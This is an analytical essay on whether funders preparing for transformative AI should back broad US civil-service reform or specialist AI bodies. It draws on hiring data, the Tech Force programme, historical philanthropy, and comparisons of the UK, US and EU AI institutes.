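These differences are large, but a reformer can't learn from them how to turn a weak official into a strong one. Moving the best officers to the worst agencies would help those agencies but weaken the ones they left. Buying standard goods cheaply is also much easier than choosing a firm that can repair hospital software during an attack.

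A second finding by Best and colleagues is more useful to a funder with little time. Russia favoured domestic manufacturers by paying winning bidders only 85% of their bid if they supplied foreign goods. When the least effective quarter of officials ran the auctions, this rule cut prices by 12%. For the most effective quarter the saving was only 0.7%, and some of the best officials ended up paying more. The preference encouraged local firms to compete, which helped weak officials because they attract few bidders. Good officials already had plenty, so discouraging foreign suppliers did more harm.

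Best and colleagues suggest that fitting a policy to the officials a government has is often more feasible than making those officials more productive. For example, shorter rules would have helped the staff that New Jersey's unemployment office already employed in 2020. A funder who expects transformative AI soon might therefore get more from simplifying a programme than from changing how the government recruits.

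### How slowly does Washington change?

Pahlka told ChinaTalk in 2026 that the United States had not had meaningful civil-service reform since 1947, and that the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 mostly tinkered. Even if we count both the 1947 and 1978 reforms as major, Congress has passed only two in the 143 years since the Pendleton Act. At that rate, the chance of another in the next five years is about 7%. The true chance may be higher, because interest in reform is probably greater now than in most of that period, but a funder should have a specific reason for assuming that it is.

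Scott Kupor, director of the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM), said in Statecraft's *Merit vs. Tenure* that most members of Congress he talks to agree that skill and performance should decide who gets and keeps a job. But he thought political realities made meaningful legislation "probably prohibitive" for now.

OPM is therefore changing the regulations it controls, including those on layoffs. They developed over about 80 years and hardly changed in the last 40. The current layoff rules rank permanent staff for retention, with disabled veterans first, then other veterans, then everyone else. Length of service and performance ratings decide the order within each group. OPM has proposed ranking staff first by performance, adding points for veterans, and using length of service only to break ties.

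The Defense Department made a similar change within about a year after Congress ordered it to, and kept the new system when Congress later softened the requirement. This shows that a narrow personnel reform can be quick and durable. But Kupor would prefer legislation, because a later administration can reverse a regulation more easily than a law.

Progress on hiring has been uneven. An earlier drive cut the average time to hire a federal employee from roughly 180 days to just over 100 in one year, still short of OPM's goal of 80 (Federal News Network, *Hiring times down, but still not fast enough*). In October 2010, agencies were already within about 20 days of the government-wide goal (Federal News Network, *OPM plan cuts hiring time*, 2010). Thirteen years later, the average was 101.2 days, up four days since 2021 (FEDmanager, *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*).

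The target for time to hire is still 80 days. OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) uses the 2024 average of 101 days as its baseline, and OPM's chief information officer now puts the average at 87 (Starr, in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*). After more than a decade of little progress, the government has closed two-thirds of the gap in about two years. Some of that improvement may be because agencies are hiring fewer people. About 122,000 people joined the federal workforce in the year to January 2026, 55% fewer than in 2024, while almost 387,000 left, according to Fortune (2026). The average could rise again when agencies return to their old rate of hiring.

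Even an 80-day hiring process is too slow for many AI emergencies. If an agency starts recruiting an engineer on the first day of a two-month attack on hospitals, the engineer will arrive after the attack is over. Faster hiring therefore helps mainly in long emergencies, or when agencies recruit before they need the staff.

Agencies do not always hire enough people in time, even when they know the deadline. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the IRS expected to hire about 2,200 people to help process returns in the 2026 filing season but had only 50 of them in place at the end of 2025. Its chief executive told Congress he had enough employees, so the shortfall may have been partly a choice.

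States may provide a quicker test of wholesale reform. North Carolina's legislature decided that the state's personnel system was unfit and asked the state's human resources director to propose a complete replacement. Pahlka, whose organisation has provided fellows to help, calls this a major reform and hopes other states will copy it. It was still a proposal when she described it in 2026, so we can't yet learn from it how long an overhaul takes to improve services. Even if it succeeded, it would not change federal hiring.

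### US Tech Force: from 10 people to 500

US Tech Force provides the best recent measure of the federal hiring lag. OPM launched it in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into government for two years. Unlike 18F's staff, its recruits work directly for the agencies that need them, as Kupor explained in Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). He wanted a first cohort of 1,000, potentially by the end of March.

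The programme had advantages that most government recruitment lacks. The administration backed it, OPM managed the applications centrally, and agencies could hire through "Schedule A", an exception to the normal competitive process. According to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by LawAI, where Winter and Bullock work, Schedule A generally shortens the usual wait of about 100 days.

| Date | People at work | Official target or forecast |
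|---|---:|---|
| December 2025 | 0 | 1,000, potentially by the end of March |
| May 2026 | About 10 | More than 100 in June |
| June 2026 | About 60 | 300–500 by the end of summer |
| November 2026 | About 500 | 1,000 in the first cohort |

The slow start was not due to a lack of applicants. Kupor (2026), in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, told agencies on 2 June that 1,829 qualified technology candidates were available to hire through Tech Force and other programmes. By late May, agencies had hired about 200 people for Tech Force, but nearly all of them were still waiting to start. "I'm learning the government hiring process does take time," Kupor said in Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026).

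FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) describes two of the obstacles. The Energy Department's chief information officer said that getting a new employee started takes a long time, even after someone else has found the candidate. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's programme for approving cloud services, wrote in a post that the preference for veterans had made hiring difficult. The government temporarily put him on administrative leave afterwards.

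Congress requires this preference, so OPM cannot waive it. In most hiring, officials score candidates out of 100 and then add five or ten points for a veteran. A programmer who scores 93 would rank below a disabled veteran who scores 85. Another old law puts disabled veterans first on some lists of eligible candidates. Kupor defends giving veterans some preference for their service, and many have relevant experience, particularly for defence and law enforcement. But the preference affects every candidate's ranking, which can matter a great deal when an agency needs one rare skill.

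Tech Force offers evidence on whether special hiring routes can replace broad reform. It had political support and a large pool of candidates. The ordinary rules on preference and onboarding still delayed it, but it added about 440 people between June and November. An OPM spokesperson told FedScoop that agencies were eager for the talent and that the programme would reach its goal.

Having 500 people at work is also not yet a payoff, because they replace only about 3% of the government's net loss of technology staff in 2025, and most need time to learn old systems. If that takes six months, they will be fully useful for only three-quarters of a two-year appointment. The first recruits will leave in 2028 unless agencies find a way to keep them. A bill introduced in the House in November would give such fellows a quicker route to permanent jobs (Newhouse (2026), in *Federal tech fellows would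 get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

### How soon might transformative AI come?

Forecasts vary widely, and they don't all describe the same event. In July 2026, Watney reported a "realistic chance" of self-reinforcing AI progress within 12 to 24 months. Watney also quotes a more cautious view from Joel Becker, who has urged economists to prepare for a more than 10% chance that AI will exceed human performance on virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years.

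"More than 10%" gives only a minimum probability, and a "realistic chance" gives no number at all. To compare such statements, suppose that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives. A 25% chance within two years then implies a median arrival date about five years away, while a chance of exactly 10% within ten years implies one about 66 years away. People who take AI seriously can therefore disagree by decades about when to expect it.

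Self-improving AI might begin years before AI changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, particularly if progress comes to depend on factories and physical experiments. A funder who reads the shortest forecasts as dates for transformative AI will therefore probably underestimate the time left. Researchers at AI companies see the technology most closely, but that gives them no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals or construction firms will adopt it.

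### Comparing reform lags with arrival dates

Let T be the time until transformative AI arrives and m its median, so there is a 50% chance that T is longer than m. With a constant yearly chance of arrival, there is a 25% chance that it takes longer than 2m, and so on. If a reform has a payoff lag of L years, the chance that it pays off first is:

P(T > L) = 2^(−L/m)

| Median time to transformative AI | Reform with a one-year lag | Two-year lag | Eight-year lag |
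|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 years | 71% | 50% | 6% |
| 5 years | 87% | 76% | 33% |
| 10 years | 93% | 87% | 57% |
| 20 years | 97% | 93% | 76% |

The Defense Department's layoff rules took about a year to take effect. Tech Force may take one to two years, counting the time its recruits need to learn their jobs. A new civil-service law could easily take eight, for example if Congress needed four years to pass it, OPM needed one to write the regulations, and agencies needed three to change their staff.

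If the median time to transformative AI is five years, a two-year reform is 2.3 times as likely to be finished in time as an eight-year one. The slower reform would therefore have to do at least 2.3 times as much good to be the better choice for AI readiness. If the median is ten years, it would have to do only about 1.5 times as much. A sweeping civil-service law might well do that, since it would affect every agency.

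The formula assumes that the reform succeeds. If the eight-year reform has only a 50% chance of passing Congress, its chance of helping in time falls from 33% to about 16%. The reduction is usually larger for projects that need new legislation than for those an agency can carry out itself.

The assumption of a constant yearly chance is also doubtful, because AI systems keep improving. If the yearly chance instead rises steadily from zero, with the same five-year median, the two-year reform has a 90% chance of being finished before transformative AI arrives, and the eight-year reform only 17%. This strengthens the case for fast reforms.

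More importantly, the formula undervalues slow reform. It treats a reform that arrives late as worthless, but the transition to transformative AI could last for years. The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests came 18 years after Hiroshima, as Watney points out, but it was still worth having. Similarly, a better unemployment system that opened in the third year of a long wave of job losses would help everyone who lost work after that.

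Suppose a late reform keeps a share r of its value. Its expected value, as a share of what it would be worth on time, is then:

P(T > L) + r × [1 − P(T > L)]

If r is a half and the median is five years, the eight-year reform keeps 66% of its value and the two-year reform keeps 88%. The faster reform then keeps 1.3 times as much of its value as the slower one, down from 2.3 times. But if the main danger is that people lose control of an AI system within weeks, r is close to zero for most government reforms. The disagreement over slow reform is therefore partly about how long the transition will last, as well as when it will begin.

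### Can reformers shorten the wait?

Because legislation is slow, Watney suggests preparing plans for the burst of lawmaking that tends to follow a shock. Without such plans, legislators may panic or accept rules written by the industry. The Pendleton Act followed such a shock, and Pahlka doubts that the White House would have created the US Digital Service without the failure of HealthCare.gov. She was working to set up the service at the time and says progress had been very slow.

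Preparing a reform before a crisis could substantially raise its chance of being finished before transformative AI arrives. Suppose the reform needs three years of drafting and coalition-building and another two to carry out, and the median time from the crisis to transformative AI is five years. The reform has a 50% chance of coming first if work starts when the crisis hits, and a 76% chance if the drafting and coalition-building are already done.

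A crisis could prompt civil-service reform in time only if it came early enough and politicians drew the right lesson from it. Covid-19 visibly overwhelmed unemployment offices, yet Congress did not rewrite the programme, and it later cut the money for improvements. After an AI-enabled cyberattack, Congress might pass a security law and leave hiring rules unchanged. Plans for civil-service reform are more likely to be useful if they explain how each change would help with the kind of crisis legislators have just seen.

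Some reforms can happen without a crisis. Federal employees applied for retirement on paper for more than 50 years until OPM introduced an online application. Kupor told a House hearing that more than 130,000 people had used it and that processing times had fallen by more than half. These are OPM's own figures, and the change took decades to arrive, but it shows that a new system can produce results soon after it opens. Still, the online application would help little in an AI emergency. A funder looking for quick results could easily end up supporting worthwhile projects like this one that have almost nothing to do with AI.

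AI may shorten some of the work. Pahlka thinks it could make it much easier to simplify New Jersey's 7,119 pages of unemployment rules, which her interviewer estimated would otherwise take tens of thousands of hours. A model could find duplicate requirements, trace each one back to a law or an old memo, and draft a shorter version. Legislators could then debate a specific proposal, which Pahlka believes would be the first real test of whether they want simpler rules.

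Agencies can also adopt AI for their own hiring. Starr says personnel staff avoid it because they would be blamed for misuse while other offices got the benefits. Many agencies had also assumed that any use of AI in hiring fell under the government's strictest safeguards. OPM has now issued guidance explaining that some uses don't, such as a tool that highlights relevant lines in a résumé while an official still considers the whole application. Clarifying a rule takes far less time than changing a law, but it can only remove obstacles caused by misunderstanding.

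Political agreement is harder to speed up. Pahlka says that AI can rewrite a law but cannot get it passed. Suppose it takes two years to simplify a set of rules and six to win approval and put the new ones into practice. If AI does the drafting ten times faster, the total falls from 8 years to 6.2, which raises the chance of finishing before transformative AI from 33% to 42%, again assuming a median of five years until it arrives. Halving the six years of approval and implementation instead, without any help from AI, would raise the chance to 50%. A funder in this position should spend more on building support among legislators and the officials who will apply the rules than on better drafting tools.

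## What has philanthropy achieved when it tried to make government work better?

Foundations have tried to improve American government for more than a century. Their strongest claim to success is the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921, which gave the federal government its first unified budget. A privately funded research institute helped Congress write it, and in 1927 that institute became part of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

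### Who deserves credit for the federal budget?

Before 1921, federal agencies sent separate spending requests to several committees of Congress, and nobody compared the total with expected revenue. Reformers had worked on a similar problem in New York City, where the Bureau of Municipal Research opened in 1907. The financier Robert Fulton Cutting and his friends were its largest donors for a decade, according to Baruch College's *The “Father” of the Research Bureau*. Greenberg's *Citizenship in the Time of Budgeting* describes how the bureau's director, Frederick Cleveland, later joined President Taft's commission on efficiency. In 1912 the commission called for a national budget. Congress refused and ordered agencies to keep submitting their requests as before.

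In 1916 several of the same reformers founded the Institute for Government Research. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, the institute's donors were the businessman Robert Brookings, J. P. Morgan, John D. Rockefeller, Cutting and Cleveland Dodge. Their money paid for studies of how Britain, France and Canada budgeted, and for a 1918 book on the problem of budgeting in the United States by the institute's director, William Willoughby. According to the Brookings Institution, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee then asked Willoughby to help draft a budget bill. Willoughby testified for it in September 1919. President Wilson vetoed the first version because it let Congress remove the new comptroller general, and President Harding signed a revised one in June 1921.

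Brookings' *Our history* goes further and says Willoughby drafted the legislation. But Saturno's *Congress and the Establishment of a National Budget System* (2023) argues that the Act grew out of Congress's own long struggle to control agency spending. The First World War had also made the problem much harder to ignore, as federal spending rose from about $2 billion in 1917 to $18.5 billion in 1919.

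The institute probably made the law better and may have made it earlier, but Congress was very unlikely to have gone without a budget for long. Even a small share of the credit could still justify the cost. Federal spending in 1921 was about $5 billion. Suppose the new system saved 1% of that, or $50 million a year, and the institute deserves a tenth of the credit for bringing it forward by one year. Its share would be $5 million. The encyclopedia entry *Brookings Institution* puts Robert Brookings's own lifetime gifts at more than $1 million.

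The saving in that example is invented, but research that Saturno cites found real improvements. Spending became less volatile, and what Congress approved came closer to what the president had requested.

### What did Rockefeller's money buy?

Rockefeller was only one of the institute's donors, and his philanthropies did most of their work on public administration after the Act passed in 1921, so that later work can't explain the Act. The Rockefeller Archive Center dates the Rockefeller Foundation's broad interest in the field to the 1930s, when the New Deal was rapidly enlarging the federal workforce. The foundation gave $1 million in 1935 and $2 million in 1938 to the Spelman Fund, which worked with associations of city managers and finance officers. It also paid for university courses that trained officials. This spending helped make public administration a profession.

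The money also changed what reformers were willing to do. William Allen, one of the New York bureau's founders, mailed out brightly coloured cards that exposed bad administration and urged citizens to demand better. Lee (2013), in *Glimpsing an Alternate Construction of American Public Administration*, describes how Rockefeller offered the bureau generous and steady funding in 1914, but only for work that avoided controversy. The board took the money and Allen left. Alasdair Roberts similarly argues that, in the following decades, scholars insisted that administration was separate from politics partly because this let the Rockefeller philanthropies fund them without seeming to meddle (abstract in Legal History Blog, *Roberts on The Rockefeller Philanthropies and the Evolution of Public Administration, 1927-36*, 2008).

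A less famous Rockefeller programme has a better claim to credit. In the early 1900s the boll weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton, was spreading east from Texas. The Department of Agriculture was paying agents to teach farmers how to cope, but it could use its money only in states the beetle had already reached. Rockefeller's General Education Board paid for agents in the states in the beetle's path (Abrahamson, Hurst and Shubinski 2013, *Democracy & Philanthropy*). The Board began with $7,000 for one agent in Mississippi in 1906 and had spent $925,750 by the summer of 1914. That year Congress created a permanent national service on the same model.

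Here the link between the grant and the result is direct. The board paid for work that the government was not allowed to do, using a method that an agricultural scientist named Seaman Knapp had developed with federal money. Congress barred the board from any part in the new service in the same year that it created the service, because members had discovered the board's agreement with the department at a time of public anger at the Rockefellers.

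### City teams, reminder letters and food stamps

Recent programmes have better evaluations, mostly of small changes. In 2011 Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, announced $24 million for "innovation teams" in five cities. Each team worked for its city's mayor on one or two problems the mayor had chosen.

The New Orleans team worked to reduce murders. Part of the city's plan was to warn gang members directly about the consequences of further shootings and offer them help to leave their gangs. The criminologists Corsaro and Engel (2015) found that murders fell by about 17% after this began, a larger fall than in comparable cities. That is impressive for a small team, although the police, prosecutors and social services did most of the work. But by 2022, after the pandemic, the city had far more murders than when the team started.

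What Works Cities, which Bloomberg Philanthropies launched in 2015 with $42 million, aimed to help 100 mid-sized cities use data and evidence. One of its partners, the Behavioural Insights Team, ran randomised trials of the letters and messages that cities send to residents. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos) followed up 73 such trials in 30 American cities. It found that cities kept using the tested message in only 27% of cases, and that strong evidence that the message worked made little difference. Adoption depended mainly on whether the city had already been sending that kind of letter. Cities kept the new wording 67% of the time when they had, and 12% of the time when the trial had introduced a new letter.

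So a reform seems much more likely to survive if it changes something officials already do. New emergency procedures seem less likely to last, because officials would hardly ever use them.

The Pew-MacArthur Results First Initiative tried to influence whole state budgets. From 2010 it helped more than two dozen states list their programmes, compare them with published research and estimate the return on each dollar. Pew and the MacArthur Foundation ended the initiative in 2023, and Pennsylvania State University took over its database of evidence. Some of the capacity remained after the grants ended, for example in Minnesota's budget office, which had built its own evaluation team. But a legislature can ignore even an excellent estimate, so the number of participating states is weak evidence of how much their spending improved.

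Some of the strongest evidence comes from Code for America, the civic technology group Jennifer Pahlka founded. Its GetCalFresh website shortened California's online application for food assistance from as much as an hour to about ten minutes. Applicants still needed an interview, and many missed the county's call. In *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues tested letting applicants call the county at a time that suited them, in a trial with about 65,000 applicants in Los Angeles. Those given this option were six percentage points more likely to get early approval, and long-term participation rose by more than two percentage points.

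In 2022 donors promised Code for America $100 million over seven years to extend its work on benefits to more states. This spending would do almost nothing about a cyberattack, but it might be among the most useful philanthropic spending of the decade if AI suddenly put many people out of work, since the same kind of interview delays many benefit claims.

### How often does reform of a whole civil service work?

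A funder who wants to reform hiring and management across a government needs to know how often similar efforts have succeeded. The World Bank has the longest record. In 1999, it reviewed its own civil-service projects since 1980 and found that only about a third of the completed ones had satisfactory outcomes. *Public Sector Reform: What Works and Why?*, a 2008 report by the Bank's evaluators, found that countries that borrowed to improve financial management or tax administration usually did improve, while those that borrowed to reform the civil service usually did not.

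Matt Andrews, who studies development at Harvard, explains many of these failures in *The Limits of Institutional Reform in Development* (2013). Governments that need a lender's approval adopt laws and offices that look like those of a well-run country, but continue to function much as before. Uganda, for example, once scored 99 out of 100 for its anti-corruption laws in an international index, but had one of the widest gaps anywhere between law and practice.

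Andrews also compared financial reforms in 31 African countries. Governments had become better at preparing budgets than at carrying them out, and reforms went further where only a few officials had to change their behaviour. That may be why civil-service projects do worse. A finance ministry can rewrite the budget calendar largely by itself, but a new system for judging performance depends on thousands of managers, many of whom are reluctant to give bad ratings.

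This base rate makes the timing problem worse. With a median of five years until transformative AI, a reform that takes eight years has a 33% chance of being completed before transformative AI arrives, assuming the reform succeeds. If only a third of such reforms succeed, the chance of success in time falls to about 11%.

An American state that asks for help has less reason to pretend it wants reform than a government in the World Bank's sample that needs a loan. North Carolina's legislature, for instance, asked for a new personnel system itself. But a foundation has less leverage than the Bank, and its projects also face reluctant managers. One third seems a reasonable starting estimate, which a funder should raise only for specific reasons, such as a governor who has already committed to the change.

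### Who is paying for this now?

The Recoding America Fund, which Pahlka co-founded, is the largest new effort devoted to government's basic machinery. It aims to raise $120 million, according to FedScoop's *In the age of DOGE, new venture aims war chest at government*. Over the planned six years, that would be $20 million a year, or about $3 for every $1 million the federal government spends.

With so little money, the fund can't pay for reform itself, so it tries to build a field of organisations that will press for it. Its chief executive explains why in *Government Reform Needs a Field* (Healy, 2026). After Pahlka's book appeared, politicians told her that the diagnosis was right but the ideas had no constituency. Defenders of the existing rules are well organised, while reformers work separately and tend to offer only technical advice. The fund therefore supports the Foundation for American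 Innovation's work with conservative officials and the Roosevelt Institute's work with progressives and public-sector unions. It has also paid for a comparison of 40 states' civil-service systems, and it lobbies through a legally separate arm.

This is almost the opposite of the deal the New York bureau made in 1914. Healy calls state capacity "inherently political" and admires the Federalist Society, the conservative legal network whose early donors waited decades for results without demanding deliverables. That history is a good argument for patience but an awkward model for donors who give because transformative AI may arrive within a few years.

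In the ChinaTalk interview, Pahlka says government must "leapfrog" into an AI era, but she also lists deterring adversaries, housing and a working safety net as reasons to fix its operating model. AI is one of several reasons for the fund, and most of the fund's work would make sense without AI.

The same is true of Coefficient Giving's Abundance and Growth Fund. The funder, then called Open Philanthropy, launched it in March 2025 with $120 million to spend over three years on speeding up economic growth and scientific progress and lowering the cost of living. Per year, that is twice what the Recoding America Fund plans to spend, but much of it is for causes such as housing, where the fund aims more to change policy than to improve administration.

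Coefficient Giving's new institutions team exists to strengthen the institutions that will handle the arrival of powerful AI. Watney announced it in July 2026 with an appeal for staff and a list of institutions worth building, but named no grants, so there are no results to judge yet. The Rockefeller Foundation (2025) also gives AI as its main reason for the AI Readiness Project, which helps states, territories and tribal nations use AI responsibly in public services. The project should help governments use AI better, but it is not designed to help them respond when somebody else's AI causes harm.

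These funders disagree about whether money or people are scarce. Healy says everyone in the state capacity field comes to see money as the binding constraint, and cites an estimate that only three cents of each philanthropic dollar spent on democracy goes to improving government's capacity. Watney expects AI philanthropy to have plenty of money but too few people able to spend it well. Both could be right about their own fields, in which case an AI funder's spare money might achieve more in state capacity than in the funder's tenth-best AI grant, even if state capacity helps with AI only a little. This is one of the better arguments for broad reform, though it would weaken as soon as AI funders found more people to fund.

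### The effective altruist debate

Effective altruists, who aim to do the most good with limited resources, usually judge a cause by how large the problem is, how neglected it is and how much progress extra money would bring. Those who favour state capacity start with the size of the problem. Charity is tiny beside public spending, and a plan to stop pandemics is of little use if the government can't carry it out. A grant that made US federal spending 0.001% more effective would be worth about $70 million a year.

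Advocates of funding state capacity accept that many groups already work on government reform, but argue that few look at capacity as a whole or try to measure what works. They cite Operation Warp Speed and the East Asian governments that adapted quickly to Covid-19 as evidence that progress is possible. They suggest fairly modest grants, for example to local technology volunteers or to one region that could serve as an example.

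The arithmetic about scale is correct, but it would support almost any project that touches the federal budget. The case for a particular grant depends on whether it can produce even that 0.001%, which sceptics doubt. Many bad rules have defenders who benefit from them, so these sceptics would want to see how reformers could win a vote or an internal agency fight. The World Bank's record supports their doubts, at least for civil-service reform.

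A more fundamental reply is based on an analogy with AI safety, where researchers worry about making AI systems more capable before anyone knows how to align them, or make them pursue what people actually want. The critics argue that strengthening a state that isn't aligned with its people's interests is just as bad. Some supporters answer that reformers should work on voting systems and better forecasting at the same time. Others note, alluding to fascism, that past efforts to align a whole state and society are nothing to be proud of. The critics respond that if alignment can't be achieved, that is even more reason not to make states more capable.

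The analogy is useful but goes too far. Governments already hold enormous power, and a weak government can also do great harm. In 2020, for example, people waited months for unemployment payments. A funder can also choose what to strengthen. Letting people choose when to call about food assistance gives a bad government almost no new power over them, while a database that combines their tax, health and immigration records might give it a great deal.

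### Why is it so hard to tell what worked?

A few successes probably account for most of the good that this kind of philanthropy does. Suppose a foundation makes 20 grants of $1 million, and 19 achieve nothing while one produces benefits worth $100 million. The programme as a whole returns $5 for every $1 spent, but an evaluator who examines five of the grants at random has a 75% chance of missing the successful one and concluding that the programme failed. It is just as easy to overrate this kind of philanthropy, because institutions publicise their successes and rarely mention the bills their research failed to pass. Brookings, for example, still writes about the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921.

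Several organisations can also claim credit for the same success. Open Philanthropy was an early funder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Watney co-founded, and the Recoding America Fund has paid the institute to record the lessons of the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises semiconductor factories. If Congress adopts those lessons, both funders could reasonably claim credit, and so could the officials who shared their knowledge with the institute. Kermit Gordon, a former president of Brookings, thought research might determine a policy through a causal chain that "may be untraceable" (quoted in Smith 2002, *Foundations and Public Policymaking*).

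Progress can also be reversed. Before joining the Recoding America Fund, Healy spent years building support for making USAID more cost-effective. By late 2024, Healy thought the coalition might be close to succeeding and was cautiously optimistic that the work could survive a change of government. The new administration dismantled the agency within months. An evaluation in December 2024 would have found real progress towards reforming an agency that was gone by the following summer.

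Funders could still learn more than they do. A fund that works with many states could help some of them two years before others and compare the two groups' hiring times and payment delays, much as economists compared post offices that adopted exams at different dates. Preparation for AI is harder to test because the emergency may never come, or may come only once. But a funder could pay for a drill that sends a state's unemployment system a simulated twentyfold surge in claims, once before the grant and again two years later, and count how many claims the staff process each time.

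## Would the same money do more in a specialist AI body?

A funder who doubts that broad reform will arrive in time can support a specialist AI body instead. Britain, the United States and the European Union each have one, but their budgets, staff and legal powers differ widely.

### Three specialist bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 and is a research directorate of the science and technology department. It has no statutory powers of its own. It reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for it. If that money covers three years, its annual funding will rise to about £106 million.

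AI companies let the AI Security Institute test leading models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and says several other national institutes use the institute's free testing software, Inspect. The institute has also published research on how AI models persuade people, and has measured how quickly open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up with the best closed ones. In tests of hacking skill, recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months earlier through most of 2025.

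The institute has no legal right to see any model. In September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer take access for granted. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require companies to report incidents or halt a release.

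CAISI, the American body, has a similar job and much less money. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it and gave it a more pro-industry purpose. By November 2026 it had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Federal Budget IQ reports that Congress set aside "up to" $10 million for it for the 2026 budget year, wording that allows the department to spend less. The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts the body's operating budget at $15 million.

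Winter and Bullock write that Britain's institute gets roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart. At $1.33 to the pound, Britain's £66 million is about $88 million, nine times Congress's figure and six times IFP's. Watney estimates that a CAISI able to carry out President Trump's AI Action Plan would cost about $84 million a year, roughly what Britain already spends on its institute.

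CAISI has problems besides money. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter asking the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. By November CAISI had stopped publishing research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

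The EU has legal powers over AI developers that Britain lacks, but it seems to have had more trouble building up expertise. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, is both a regulator and a centre of expertise. Under the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, developers of the most advanced models have to document the models' risks and their own safety measures, and send some of those documents to the Office. The Act also gave the Commission the power to test models and fine developers from August 2026. But Winter and Bullock report that the EU is struggling to fill important AI posts, partly because hiring is slow and there is political pressure to recruit proportionally from every member state. Most of the leading companies are American, which also limits what European officials can find out about them.

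### How Britain hired from AI companies

British civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition, but in the AI industry a successful candidate may start within a week of applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission enforces the rules on open competition and can make exceptions when the civil service's needs justify them. In 2024 the AI Security Institute asked the commission for help.

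The commission responded with a new kind of exception, the "class approval". The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) explains that one such approval covers several appointments, and that a department can get it before knowing whom it will appoint. The institute had to hire only for agreed types of role, interview candidates several times on their technical skills and behaviour, and report regularly on its hiring. As the commission grew more confident in the process, it let the department make more appointments this way.

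The AI Security Institute also needed flexibility on pay. It has advertised a research post outside the standard pay framework for government technologists, and its advertisement for a *Chief Research Officer* offered £230,000–£240,000. That is still less than AI companies pay, but it has been enough to attract senior people. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance team, became the institute's chief technology officer and, in September 2026, its vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

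Supporters of either kind of funding can cite this history. The ordinary rules were too slow for hiring AI researchers, but the institute got round them without a new law or an overhaul of the civil service. The commission has since offered class approvals to other organisations, so a narrow exception has become a modest general reform. However, these appointments last only for a fixed period, so the institute may have to keep replacing people who have just learned how government works.

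### What can a funder buy?

A small budget is one of the main attractions of a specialist body. The gap between CAISI's $15 million and Watney's $84 million is $69 million a year, which is tiny by federal standards but too much for most foundations to provide indefinitely. A foundation can instead try to persuade Congress to pay. If a $2 million campaign had a 10% chance of securing that sum for one year, it would bring in $6.9 million of public money on average, and more if Congress renewed the funding.

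Spending more on a specialist AI body has influential supporters. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June 2026 a House committee advanced Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Tech Jack Solutions describes another draft bill that would authorise $100 million a year for three years, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

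Watney blames CAISI's small budget largely on inertia, competing priorities and a lack of political attention, all of which a good campaign could change. This convincingly explains the budget, but not why a body with so much support stopped publishing its research. A funder would also need to campaign for CAISI's freedom to publish, which the White House might resist more strongly than a larger budget.

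In Britain, outside donors can fund some of the institute's work directly. OpenAI has pledged £5.6 million to its Alignment Project, which funds alignment research, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This creates a conflict of interest, because the institute also tests OpenAI's models. A foundation with no stake in an AI company could give the same amount without that conflict. But with £120 million of new public funding on the way, a private grant to the institute may add less than it would have a year earlier.

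Specialist bodies also offer speed and skills that governments rarely have elsewhere, as the British institute showed when it quickly tested Claude Mythos Preview. Because its staff concentrate on one subject, they can repeat the same measurements for years, which is how they noticed that open-weight models were catching up faster.

### Where specialists depend on everyone else

With a gap of four to seven months, hospitals and banks know roughly how long they have to repair flaws before anyone can download a model that can exploit them, but their own staff still have to make the repairs.

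Other parts of government also have to do much of the practical work. Britain's October announcement included £70 million for a separate centre to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for cyber defence. President Trump's June order on AI security gave instructions to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many British regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them. A larger testing institute would not provide that coordination.

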